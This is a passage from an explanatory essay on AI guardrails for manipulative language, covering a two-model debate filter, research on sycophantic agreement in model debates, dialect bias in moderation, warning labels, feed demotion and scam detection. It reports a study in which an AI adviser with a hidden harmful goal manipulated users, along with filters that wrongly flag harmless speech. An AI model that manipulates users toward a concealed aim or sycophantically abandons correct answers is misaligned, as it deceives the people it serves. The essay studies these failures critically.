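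System administrators set the acceptable range. Chang says that ethical norms, law and social values should inform their choice, and he mentions documentation requirements and "potential oversight mechanisms" as checks on their power. He describes no way for the writer of a flagged message to appeal, which matters when the administrator has a stake in the outcome. If the landlord's company runs the filter on its own complaints line, a narrow range will keep many angry letters from its staff, including some they ought to read.

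### The debate step by step

1. DIKE finds that a message falls outside the range and proposes a change to its emotions.
2. Both models break the decision into subtopics. For the tenant's letter, these might be whether her anger threatens anyone and how tenants in her city usually complain.
3. DIKE defends its decision and ERIS opposes it, using cultural context that somebody has supplied. Each makes an opening statement at a "contentiousness" of 90 per cent.
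4. They rebut each other in rounds, and the program lowers the contentiousness before each round.
5. Once it drops below 10 per cent, both models make closing remarks.
6. If they agree that the message breaks the rules, the program rewrites it or the platform withholds it. If they reach an impasse, human moderators decide.

In both the 2024 and the 2025 paper, the program divides the contentiousness by 1.2 each time. The first rebuttals are at 75 per cent and the twelfth at 90 / 1.2¹², or about 10.1 per cent. The next division gives 8.4 per cent, which ends the debate after 12 rounds of rebuttal. In Chang's slides, the program multiplies by 0.8 instead, so the value falls below the limit at the tenth update (90 × 0.8¹⁰, or about 9.7 per cent), unless a cap on the number of rounds stops the debate sooner. The starting value and the divisor predate the guardrail and appear in *SocraSynth* (2024),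 which describes a system for debates on any subject.

The models' instructions set contentiousness as a number, and a table in *Ensuring Ground Truth Accuracy in Healthcare with the EVINCE framework* (2024) illustrates its effect. In a debate on gene editing, a model set to 0.9 is highly confrontational and writes that the technique "should NOT be allowed". At 0.7 it writes that "serious concerns remain", and at 0.5 it gives equal weight to benefits and risks. The setting therefore changes the model's position as well as its tone, and can do so without new evidence about gene editing.

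The published algorithm also returns two sets of arguments but no verdict. Chang mentions both consensus and impasse, but the algorithm in the papers has no test to distinguish them. The slides add a step that evaluates the strength of the arguments and an output called the final decision.

### The kiss on both cheeks

The slides give one example of a cultural correction. A user writes that men normally greet friends and colleagues with a kiss on each cheek. DIKE flags the sentence as inappropriate for promoting "non-heteronormative behavior". ERIS challenges the flag because the user is in France, where *la bise* is a standard greeting, and the message passes with a note about the culture.

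The outcome is right, but the reasoning is worrying. A calm sentence about men kissing doesn't pressure anyone, so the flag was a mistake in every country. ERIS corrects it only for France. If the same user had written from a country without the custom, this argument would not have applied, and the flag might well have stood. The better objection is that the rule itself was bad, and cultural context can distract from that.

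The example also has little to do with emotion. DIKE flags the sentence for its topic, which an ordinary topic filter could have done. A more useful example would have shown ERIS defending a heated message, such as the tenant's, against a charge of excessive anger.

Chang's other examples are ethnic terms that can be neutral among members of a group but deeply offensive when outsiders use them. In these cases, context does change how the words affect a reader. But ERIS would need information about who is speaking to whom, which a country setting doesn't provide.

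### Where the local knowledge comes from

In the 2025 paper, DIKE and ERIS are independent models with separate architectures and parameters. Separate models can still have the same gaps if they learned from similar text. Instructing a model to argue from a local point of view can bring out something it learned but hadn't used, but can't supply a custom it never learned, and a model told to object may invent one.

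*Multiple LLM Agents Debate for Equitable Cultural Alignment* (Ki, Rudinger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test close to this problem. The test used about 2,600 short stories on etiquette in 75 countries. For each story, a model had to say whether the characters followed the local norm, broke it or did neither. In the debates, two models answered, commented on each other's answers and then answered again. If they still disagreed, a larger model, Gemma-2-27B, decided.

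The smaller models averaged about 67 per cent accuracy alone, and pairs of them reached 76 per cent after debate and adjudication, but all of those debates included the relevant norm in writing. Gemma-2-27B, working alone, was right 56 per cent of the time without the written norm and 79 per cent with it. Only two of the 21 pairings beat 79 per cent in the standard debate, both at just under 80 per cent.

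| Method | Written norm supplied? | Stories judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-27B alone | No | 55.8% |
| Gemma-2-27B alone | Yes | 79.2% |
| Two smaller models in debate, average of 21 pairings | Yes | 76.3% |

So if an operator has the local norm in writing, one good model that reads it may do as well as a debate. Without the norm, these results are no evidence that a debate would produce it. Larger and newer models probably know more etiquette than the ones Ki and colleagues tested. The task was also easier than ERIS's, because each story has one norm and one correct answer, whereas people in the same city may disagree about how angry a complaint should sound.

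Chang says that ERIS receives specific cultural contexts. If the administrators write them, its arguments will reflect their picture of the local culture, which may leave out immigrants, young people or anyone else they don't know well. Chang lists the reinforcement of dominant norms as a possible harm if the debating models lack diversity.

### Agreement without better reasons

A debater may come to agree because the other side made a good argument or because the debater gave in. Yao, Shang and colleagues (2025), in *Peacemaker or Troublemaker*, studied giving in, which they treat as a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree too readily. They had models debate multiple-choice questions for five rounds and looked at cases in which the debaters initially disagreed and at least one was right. When two copies of Llama 3.3 debated common-sense questions, the two did not both end with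 the right answer in 86 per cent of those cases. When a third model acted as judge, it chose the wrong answer in 41 per cent.

The 86 per cent includes debates that ended in continued disagreement. In Chang's system those would go to a person, so the figure overstates the danger for ERIS. The two debaters together were also only slightly less accurate than one model alone (83.7 against 85.0 per cent). More troublingly, debaters that dropped correct answers more often also scored higher for echoing the other side (a correlation of 0.90). Some of that correlation probably arises because the automated scorer was instructed to look for changed answers.

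Yao and colleagues then told debaters how agreeable to be, on a scale from "troublemaker" to "peacemaker". The worst results usually came from highly agreeable pairs, and some of the best from a mixture. The differences were mostly small. For two copies of Qwen3 on common-sense questions, accuracy ranged only from 82.0 to 83.9 per cent. But the direction is awkward for Chang's schedule, which turns both sides into peacemakers at the same time, just before they conclude. (The debaters in the experiment kept one character throughout, so it isn't a direct test of a gradual change.)

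Human moderators won't necessarily catch these failures. *From Debate to Decision* (2026) warns that debating models can agree unanimously on a wrong answer through social reinforcement, and Chang's rule sends a case to a person only when the models reach an impasse. This happened in about 5 per cent of cases in his preliminary tests. At that rate, moderators would see 50 of every 1,000 flagged messages and the models would settle the other 950. If the models were wrong in a tenth of those, no moderator would review the 95 mistakes.

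Chang adds that feedback from moderators can adjust ERIS's sensitivity and gradually reduce the number of impasses. Fewer impasses could mean that ERIS has learned to judge better, or only that it has learned to concede more often.

More critics might not fix this. *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (2025) reports that models that start in a correct majority nearly always keep their answer, but a wrong majority suppresses their ability to correct themselves. If an operator replaced ERIS with five critics, one for each of five communities, four uninformed critics could outweigh the one that understood the message. *The Cost of Consensus* (2026) also favours having a model correct its own work in isolation over unguided debate between copies of one model. But DIKE and ERIS are meant to be separate models with assigned roles, which may protect them from some of the pressure to agree.

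An experiment could test whether DIKE is persuaded by ERIS's argument or just gives in to its objection. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) compares what a model does when it reconsiders its answer on its own, when it sees only other models' answers, and when it also sees their reasons. A similar test of the guardrail would have DIKE review the tenant's letter alone, then with a bare "this should pass" from ERIS, then with ERIS's full argument. If the bare objection changed DIKE's decision as often as the full argument did, the argument would be adding nothing.

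### What a debate has to improve

Chang (2024), in *EVINCE*, a paper on managing such debates, supplies a good way to measure their value. He added it in a revision of September 2026, which also withdraws his earlier claim to have proved a theorem about the best way to pair models. Let p be the probability that the first answer is right, r the probability that debate repairs a wrong answer, and f the probability that it spoils a right one. Then

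change in accuracy = (1 − p) × r − p × f

Suppose DIKE's first decisions are right 60 per cent of the time, and debate corrects 30 per cent of the wrong ones but makes 10 per cent of the right ones wrong. Accuracy rises by 0.4 × 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 percentage points. If DIKE is right 80 per cent of the time, the same debate lowers accuracy by 2 points, because there are fewer wrong decisions to correct and more right ones to change. Chang also concludes that a debate must revise more selectively as the underlying model improves. He accepts that agreement doesn't show that a debate has succeeded, since two models can agree on a wrong answer.

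Evaluations of a guardrail should report r and f separately. ERIS reviews only flagged messages, and if manipulation is rare, most flags will be wrong. A debate that cancelled every flag would then have very high accuracy while letting all the manipulation through.

The 2025 paper reports neither number, although one of its stated aims is to test whether ERIS prevents excessive censorship. The study devoted to that aim says that DIKE and ERIS depart from a model's default responses when they take opposite sides, and that their debate reduces subjectivity and adapts better to different cultures. It doesn't count the harmless messages that DIKE flagged and ERIS cleared. The slides repeat the claim about adapting to cultures without giving a figure. The impasse rate measures how often the two models disagree, not how often they are right.

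A small test would be enough to check the claim that the debate reduces censorship. Researchers could collect 200 harmless messages that DIKE had flagged and 200 that it had flagged correctly, with people from the relevant communities deciding which were which. They could then count how many from each group the debate released. Until someone does this, the claim is plausible but untested.

### When anger fits

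The tenant's letter raises a deeper objection than the risk of error. Even if the filter read her emotions perfectly, it might be wrong to count rage against a message. In *The Aptness of Anger* (2018), the philosopher Amia Srinivasan argues that anger can be apt, meaning that it fits a real wrong, even when it is counterproductive. She compares apt anger to appreciating beauty, because both are ways of taking in how things are.

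1. Intense anger is sometimes apt.
2. People who suffer more wrongs have more occasions for apt anger.
3. A filter that flags or dampens intense anger will therefore act on their messages more often than on other people's.
4. Losing the anger costs them something, even if every fact survives.

If all four are true, the filter places an extra burden on the people with the most to complain about. Critics of "tone policing" similarly object when people respond to the tone of a grievance and so avoid its substance. In a 1981 speech, *The Uses of Anger*, the writer Audre Lorde recalled a white woman who asked her to say how she felt, but not too harshly. A filter could impose the same condition on millions of people before anyone had read what they wrote.

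A platform might dispute the fourth premise by saying that calm complaints work better, so dampening the letter helps the tenant. It may be right about her chances with the landlord, but on Srinivasan's account this doesn't make the tenant's anger any less fitting. Srinivasan describes having to choose between apt anger and one's own interests as an injustice in itself, because the burden falls on the person who was wronged. If the platform rewrites the letter, it makes that choice for the tenant.

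The third premise is easier to attack because it depends on what the filter looks for. A filter could target pressure on the reader and ignore the writer's feelings. It would then flag a tenant for trying to frighten his landlord with "Answer tonight or I'll make you sorry", but not for telling him "I am sick with rage".

Chang would presumably welcome this reply, since he wants guardrails to preserve "emotional authenticity", but his method makes it hard to carry out. DIKE's emotion vector doesn't clearly separate what a writer feels from what the text makes a reader feel, and DIKE corrects anger by moving the text towards tolerance. That would change the opinion the tenant is expressing, since she is writing because she won't tolerate the mould.

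The reply also has limits. People can use anger to pressure others, as violent partners do, and "brandishing anger" is one of the techniques in the MentalManip dataset. Exempting every expression of feeling would make it easy for bullies to get past the guardrail. Some legitimate messages also press their readers quite hard.

### A victim, a protester and a charity

Three invented messages test the reply.

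- A victim's statement to a court: "He broke my jaw in front of our son. I still can't sleep, I flinch when a car slows down outside, and I hate him."
- A protest speech: "The council knew for two years that the water was poisoned, and it let our children drink it. If that doesn't make you angry, what would? March with us on Saturday."
- A charity appeal: "Daniel is four and hasn't eaten since Sunday. Your coffee this morning cost more than his food for a day. Don't turn away."

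| Message | Filter for intense emotion | Filter for pressure on the reader | What a reviewer would need to know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Victim's statement | Flags it | Passes it | Nothing more |
| Protest speech | Flags it | Probably flags it for shaming | Whether the council knew |
| Charity appeal | May flag it for sadness | Flags it for guilt | Whether Daniel's case is real and the money would feed him |

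A filter that looks for pressure succeeds most clearly with the victim's statement, which is full of fear and hatred but asks the court for nothing. Toning the statement down to "I have had some difficulties since the incident" would also make it much less accurate. A court hears such a statement to learn what the crime did to her, so her fear is part of the facts.

The protest speech is harder to judge because the speaker wants the crowd to become angry and suggests that something is wrong with anyone who doesn't. If the council did poison the water and hide it, the anger she asks for is justified, but if she made the story up, the same words are manipulation. Telling the two apart requires a water report, and ERIS wouldn't help by arguing that fiery speeches are customary in her city. If the council runs the platform, the official who set the acceptable range may also be the person she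 is accusing.

The charity appeal looks a lot like version B of the loan letter, since both use guilt to get money from a reader who can't easily check the story. But guilt may be an apt response to the appeal. Perhaps a reader who can easily afford a child's food should feel some discomfort about ignoring him, whereas a reader who doesn't need a loan fails nobody by turning it down. Another reader of the same appeal may have skipped the coffee because she is short of money herself. The filter would correctly detect that both messages press on guilt, but deciding whether the pressure is fair takes facts about Daniel, the charity and the reader.

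### Uneven mistakes

A filter for pressure can still treat groups unequally if it misclassifies their language. The best-known evidence concerns offensive language. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) found that classifiers trained on widely used datasets were up to twice as likely to label tweets in African American English offensive as other tweets. The bias came partly from the human labels, which already linked features of the dialect to toxicity. Annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive when the researchers told them it was probably in that dialect.

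That last result is some of the better evidence for the idea behind ERIS, because it shows that context can correct a judgement. But the people in that case received true information about the dialect. A model that has to guess the dialect or the writer's background could add a stereotype instead.

The problem persisted after the early classifiers. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, found that language models attached more negative stereotypes to writers of African American English, even when the text never mentioned race. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Moderation*, audited five commercial moderation services and found that they often relied on words for a group, such as "black", to predict hate speech. The services flagged too much counter-speech and too many reclaimed slurs, yet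 missed hate speech that avoided explicit wording. A filter that treats a group's vocabulary as hostile could plausibly also treat its emphatic phrasing as pressure, though neither study measured errors in detecting pressure or guilt, and companies have since replaced many of the models tested.

The etiquette test suggests a similar gap between cultures. Without written norms, models were on average only 82 per cent as accurate on stories from African and Islamic countries as on stories from English-speaking ones. Supplying the norms raised this ratio to 94 per cent and debate raised it to 95 per cent, so here too most of the improvement came from the written norms.

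An overall error rate can hide such gaps. Suppose a platform carries 9,000 harmless posts in a majority dialect and 1,000 in a minority one, and its filter wrongly flags 5 per cent of the first and 10 per cent of the second. The overall rate is 5.5 per cent, close to the majority's rate. The platform then has a second model review the flagged posts. This model handles the majority dialect better, so it clears 60 per cent of the wrongly flagged posts in that dialect but only 30 per cent in the other. The rates fall to 2 and 7 per cent, which leaves both groups better off, but speakers of the minority dialect now face three and a half times the majority's risk of a wrongful flag, up from twice the risk before the review.

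## Warning, blocking, demoting or rewriting

The harm from a wrongful flag depends on what the operator does next. A guardrail can attach a warning to a flagged message, block it, rewrite it, or demote it by showing it lower in a feed, where fewer people will see it. For example, a filter might wrongly flag version A of the loan letter, the plain and complete one, because "closes on Friday" resembles false urgency.

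| Action | What the mistake costs the reader | What the reader learns |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | She reads a fair offer with undeserved suspicion | That the filter objects, and why, if the warning explains it |
| Blocking | She loses an offer she might have wanted | At most, that the platform withheld something |
| Demotion | She may never scroll far enough to see the offer | Nothing |
| Rewriting | She may lose a fact, such as the closing date | Nothing, unless the platform marks the change |

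Of the four responses, only a warning leaves the text unchanged and in its place, so the reader can compare it with the filter's judgement. That makes a warning the natural default, provided that warnings protect people.

### Warnings in a live conversation

*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* tested DISARM, an interface that exposes an AI adviser's tactics, with 488 people in the US. Each person chose a topic from a short list and asked the adviser about it. The adviser, which ran on Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had a harmful hidden goal, such as nudging someone who asked about managing money towards high-risk decisions. The researchers randomly assigned 238 people to use the adviser through DISARM and 250 to use the same adviser in an ordinary chat window.

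DISARM has four parts.

1. After the adviser's third reply, a notice appears in the middle of the screen. It warns that the chatbot could be manipulative and names the kind of pressure in the latest reply. A short tutorial follows.
2. A small tag under each manipulative reply, including the earlier ones, gives the kind of pressure: emotional, cognitive or social.
3. A user who opens a tagged reply sees the relevant phrase highlighted, with the name of the tactic, a sentence on how it may be working and the hidden goal it may serve.
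4. A summary in the style of a nutrition label gives the share of replies that used a tactic and describes what a healthier assistant would have done.

Users must see the notice and the tutorial, but can mostly ignore the rest. In an early version, a panel beside the chat listed every tactic so far. Testers found the panel overwhelming and rarely used it, so the researchers removed it.

Participants sent seven to ten messages. Before and after the conversation, they rated how true they thought a statement was on a scale from 0 to 100. Higher ratings meant more agreement with the adviser's harmful position. Ratings rose by an average of 15.30 points without DISARM and 3.30 points with it, a 78 per cent smaller increase.

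The 12-point difference is more informative than the percentage reduction. The researchers offered people topics on which their ratings and confidence were low, and low ratings tend to rise a little when people rate the same topic again, whatever happens in between. If this accounted for 2 points of the rise in each group, the adviser's own effect would be 13.3 points without DISARM and 1.3 with it. The difference would still be 12 points, but the reduction would be 90 per cent.

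Individual results varied widely. Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores, was 0.50. If the shifts followed a bell curve, about three in ten warned participants would still have moved 15 points or more towards the adviser's position.

Warned participants also rated the adviser as less ethical (d = 0.85), less well-intentioned (0.84) and less reliable (0.78). Their intention to act on its advice fell less (0.52). Some may have planned to follow advice they had reason to distrust, although a dishonest adviser can also give sensible advice. Confidence in the final rating rose by about 11 points in both groups. This doesn't necessarily mean the warnings failed, because a person can become surer of an opinion by defending it.

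The researchers classified all 1,927 messages from the warned group. In 40.5 per cent, the person showed no resistance, as in "Ok thank you, that could be helpful". People argued with the content of the advice in 28.4 per cent and tried to redirect the adviser in 24.0 per cent, for example by asking about other options. They challenged the adviser's motives in only 4.6 per cent. People who resisted less tended to move further towards the adviser's position (a correlation of 0.28), perhaps because they were easier to persuade to begin with.

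The 40.5 per cent figure covers messages sent both before and after the warning. Participants sent about eight messages each, and the notice appeared only after the third reply, so perhaps a third of the messages came before it. The share without resistance may have been lower afterwards. The researchers didn't classify the other group's messages, so how far the warnings increased resistance is also unknown.

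### Accurate warnings only

DISARM's tags came from the adviser's plan for each reply. A platform that checks someone else's chatbot cannot see that plan, and the researchers' text-only classifier did little better than chance. The experiment therefore shows what accurate warnings can do, but it did not test warnings from a real detector.

Every participant also had a manipulative adviser, so the researchers could not measure the harm caused by false warnings. Warned participants rated the adviser lower on all ten measures, including the accuracy of its advice. They may have used the tags to recognise manipulation, or simply stopped believing anything the adviser said. Either reaction protects people from an adviser with a harmful goal, but the second would also make them reject good advice from an honest one.

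An extra group who talked to an honest adviser whose replies carried false warning tags could separate the two explanations. If they ignored its advice just as readily, the warnings would be producing general distrust. There is already a hint that distrust can spread. After the researchers revealed the hidden goal to everyone at the end, both groups trusted AI assistants in general less than before. The belief that such assistants have their users' interests at heart fell further in the warned group (d = 0.32).

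Research on labels for social media posts comes a little closer to measuring false warnings. *Flagging Emotional Manipulation* (Jamieson, Hara and Akiyama, 2025) reports a survey of 945 Americans about true and false health posts with warnings about manipulative content. Reactions differed by type of label. But a true post can still be manipulative, so a warning on one isn't always a mistake.

### Reassured into staying

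The DISARM researchers worry that their interface could become a "protective honeypot", which alerts people to manipulation while implying that they can safely continue. An imperfect detector would probably increase this danger, because if it tagged some manipulative replies and missed others, users could reasonably take the untagged ones for honest advice. The experiment couldn't test whether warnings keep people in a manipulative conversation, because participants had to send at least seven messages.

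Warnings can also fail because people stop noticing those they see too often. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* cites earlier research which found that disclosing an adviser's bias can backfire by making people feel more pressure to follow advice they distrust.

The researchers therefore suggest a graduated response. An interface could first help the user ask for evidence or another point of view. If the manipulation is severe or persistent, it could offer a clear way out, such as a different assistant or a source that isn't AI. They also want the system to change when a user objects, by dropping its hidden goal or stopping a manipulative reply before anyone reads it. This is a good plan for a company whose chatbot picked up the behaviour in training, but a company that gave its chatbot a secret sales target has much less reason to adopt it.

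### Moving hostile posts down a feed

Unlike a warning, demotion works even if the reader doesn't notice it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2025), in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, tested demotion on X with 1,256 people during the 2024 US presidential campaign. An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method in detail.

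Participants were Democrats and Republicans who agreed to install a browser extension. A language model checked the political posts in their feeds for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and social distrust. A post with at least four counted as polarising. The extension left the feed unchanged for three days, then reordered it for seven.

The researchers ran two experiments in parallel, each with its own control group. In one, with 727 people, the extension moved polarising posts down the feed, which cut exposure to them by 91 per cent. In the other, with 529 people, it inserted such posts at random positions in the feed, which raised exposure by 23 per cent. Participants answered short surveys in the feed and a longer one afterwards.

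| Difference from the control group, on scales of 0 to 100 | Fewer polarising posts | More polarising posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

Piccardi and colleagues compare the changes in warmth after the week-long experiment to about three years of change in American public feeling. However, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain of 2.11 runs from 0.15 to 4.06, so the true effect could be very small. The changes in anger and sadness did not show up in the survey afterwards. Seeing fewer polarising posts did not make people feel calmer, even while they were scrolling.

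The extension deleted nothing, and anyone who scrolled far enough would reach the demoted posts, which makes demotion milder than blocking. In *New research reveals algorithms' hidden political power*, from Northeastern Global News, Chenyan Jia, one of the researchers, said the team was being careful because of "censorship concerns". But about three quarters of participants noticed no effect on their experience of X, and people can't object to a change they don't notice. These participants had agreed to an experiment, whereas readers and writers on an ordinary platform might never find out that posts had been demoted.

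Even with a low error rate, demotion could hide many harmless posts without readers noticing. The extension demoted an average of 85 posts per person per day, although the median was 22. If one flag in ten were wrong, an average of eight or nine harmless posts per person would be pushed out of sight every day.

A platform also has to be willing to demote posts that hold people's attention. The 2024 version of the paper found no significant change in time spent, likes or reposts. But according to The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility*, people with cleaner feeds in the published study spent slightly less time on X and gave fewer likes.

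A larger experiment found smaller effects. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* reports on 9,386 people who used Facebook, X or Reddit for six months with either one of five alternative rankings or no change. On average, the new rankings reduced an index of polarisation by 0.03 standard deviations. People given them spent slightly less time on Facebook and Reddit and slightly more on X, and reported slightly worse experiences. The sample includes only people who kept the study's extension for at least a week; 17,095 had first installed it, according to the full paper, *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026).

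One of the five rankings is close to a guardrail for linguistic behaviour. It moved posts up if they had qualities that might bridge divisions and down if they contained insults, attacks on identity, alienation or moral outrage. It lowered the index by 0.042 standard deviations, but the experiment was too small to show whether it worked better than the other four. Moving posts down for moral outrage would also count against the tenant who wrote that she was "sick with rage" about the mould. She could still post her complaint, but fewer people would read it, and being read is much of the reason to complain in public.

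Neither experiment tested posts chosen because they used guilt-tripping or false urgency. Demotion also works only in a ranked feed. An operator can't move a private letter or a chatbot's reply lower, so it has to choose between warning, blocking and rewriting.

### Scam warnings on phones

Android's Scam Detection judges how a conversation develops and warns the user if it looks suspicious. Google's *New AI-Powered Scam Detection Features to Help Protect You on Android* explains that older spam filters act before a conversation starts, whereas many scams begin innocently and turn dangerous later. Scam Detection runs a model on the phone that looks for suspicious patterns in text messages as they arrive. If it finds one, it warns the user, who can dismiss the warning or report and block the sender. During a phone call, it alerts the user with sound, vibration and an on-screen message, for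 instance when a caller asks for gift cards to complete a delivery.

Several design choices limit the harm from a wrong flag. The conversation continues unless the user ends it, and the user can dismiss a warning about a text message with one tap. The version for calls is off until the user turns it on. Neither version checks conversations with the user's contacts, which should improve precision because scams presumably come more often from strangers. But this also excludes relatives and partners, who may know best how to make the user feel guilty.

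Google's *Staying One Step Ahead* describes an expansion to job scams and to romance scams, in which a stranger builds a relationship over a long period before suggesting a fake investment. It also describes an IT professional who took a convincing call about a "suspicious charge" from someone posing as his bank. A warning made him pause, hang up and check his bank's app, which showed no such charge. Companies choose which success stories to publish, but this one illustrates how a warning can help without proving that a call is a scam, by giving the person time to check a source the caller doesn't control.

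It is hard to tell how often the warnings are right. According to Google's help page *Use Scam Detection*, the feature is not fully accurate and misses some scams. The two announcements don't report how often it warns people about honest callers. Google's figure of over 10 billion suspected malicious calls and messages a month counts everything its defences blocked or flagged, including any mistakes.

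Fraud is also easier to detect than manipulation in general. A request for gift cards is suspicious in almost any conversation, while "if you cared about your family" could come from a scammer, a lawful lender or a worried sister.

Google's *How we’re using AI to combat the latest scams* describes a gentler form of blocking. When Chrome's model on Android flags a notification, the browser hides it and shows a warning in its place. The user can unsubscribe from the site or view the hidden text, and can allow the site's future notifications if the warning was wrong. Users who check can therefore recover a wrongly flagged message with little effort. With IBM's filter, described earlier, the reader gets only a notice that harmful text was removed.

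Rewriting could have a similar safeguard if the platform marked the change and let readers open the original with one tap. Without that, readers can't tell when a rewrite has lost a fact, and automatic checks can miss the loss too. Rewriting is easier to justify when a chatbot produced the text, because the company can regenerate its own model's output without altering what a person wrote.

### How sure the filter has to be

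The right action depends partly on p, which again stands for the probability that a message is manipulative. For each action,

expected cost = p × (harm that remains if the flag is right) + (1 − p) × (cost if the flag is wrong)

The first example, with invented numbers, is a scam that does 10 units of harm on average if nobody intervenes. A warning halves that harm, which is a more cautious guess than DISARM's 78 per cent, but does 1 unit of harm if the message is honest. Blocking prevents all the harm from a scam but does 6 units if the message is honest, because the reader may have needed it.

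| Probability that the message is a scam | Leave it alone | Warn | Block |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% | 0.7 | 1.3 | 5.6 |
| 40% | 4.0 | 2.6 | 3.6 |
| 90% | 9.0 | 4.6 | 0.6 |

With these numbers, the operator should leave the message alone if p is below about 17 per cent, warn the reader if p is between 17 and 50 per cent, and block the message if p is higher. The first row uses the precision calculated earlier for a filter when only 1 per cent of messages are manipulative. At that precision, even a mild warning does more harm than good.

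Unlike a scam, version B of the loan letter contains a real offer. Suppose that losing the true terms does its reader 5 units of harm. Blocking and warning then both leave 5 units of harm when the flag is right, but when it is wrong, blocking does 6 units of harm and a warning does 1. A warning is therefore the better choice unless the flag is certain to be right.

### Choosing for the three letters

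The platform should deliver version A unchanged. If the filter flags the closing date, the platform can check the lender's records and drop the flag if the offer does close on Friday. Without records, an ordinary deadline is too weak a sign of manipulation to justify a warning.

Version B should reach the reader with its figures intact and a warning beside the last two sentences, such as "This passage uses guilt to hurry you. The letter says the offer is open until Friday." The warning describes the text without guessing at the lender's motives, and the reader can check the date. Silently rewriting the letter into version A would remove the pressure, but it would also hide that this lender tries to shame its customers, which is worth knowing before borrowing. If the lender's own chatbot drafted the letter, the lender should instead delete the two sentences and confirm that all the terms are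 still there before sending it.

If version B appeared as an advertisement in a feed, the platform could also demote it until the lender removed the two sentences. The platform should tell the lender why, so the lender can correct the text or dispute the flag.

Version C contains nothing a text filter could flag, and a warning about emotional pressure would be false. Demoting the letter would reduce the number of people misled, but those who saw it would still get the price wrong. If the platform has the lender's price list, it should deliver the letter with a separate note giving the $150 fee. Blocking becomes reasonable if the lender keeps leaving the fee out after the platform asks for it, because the decision is then based on a documented omission rather than a guess about tone.
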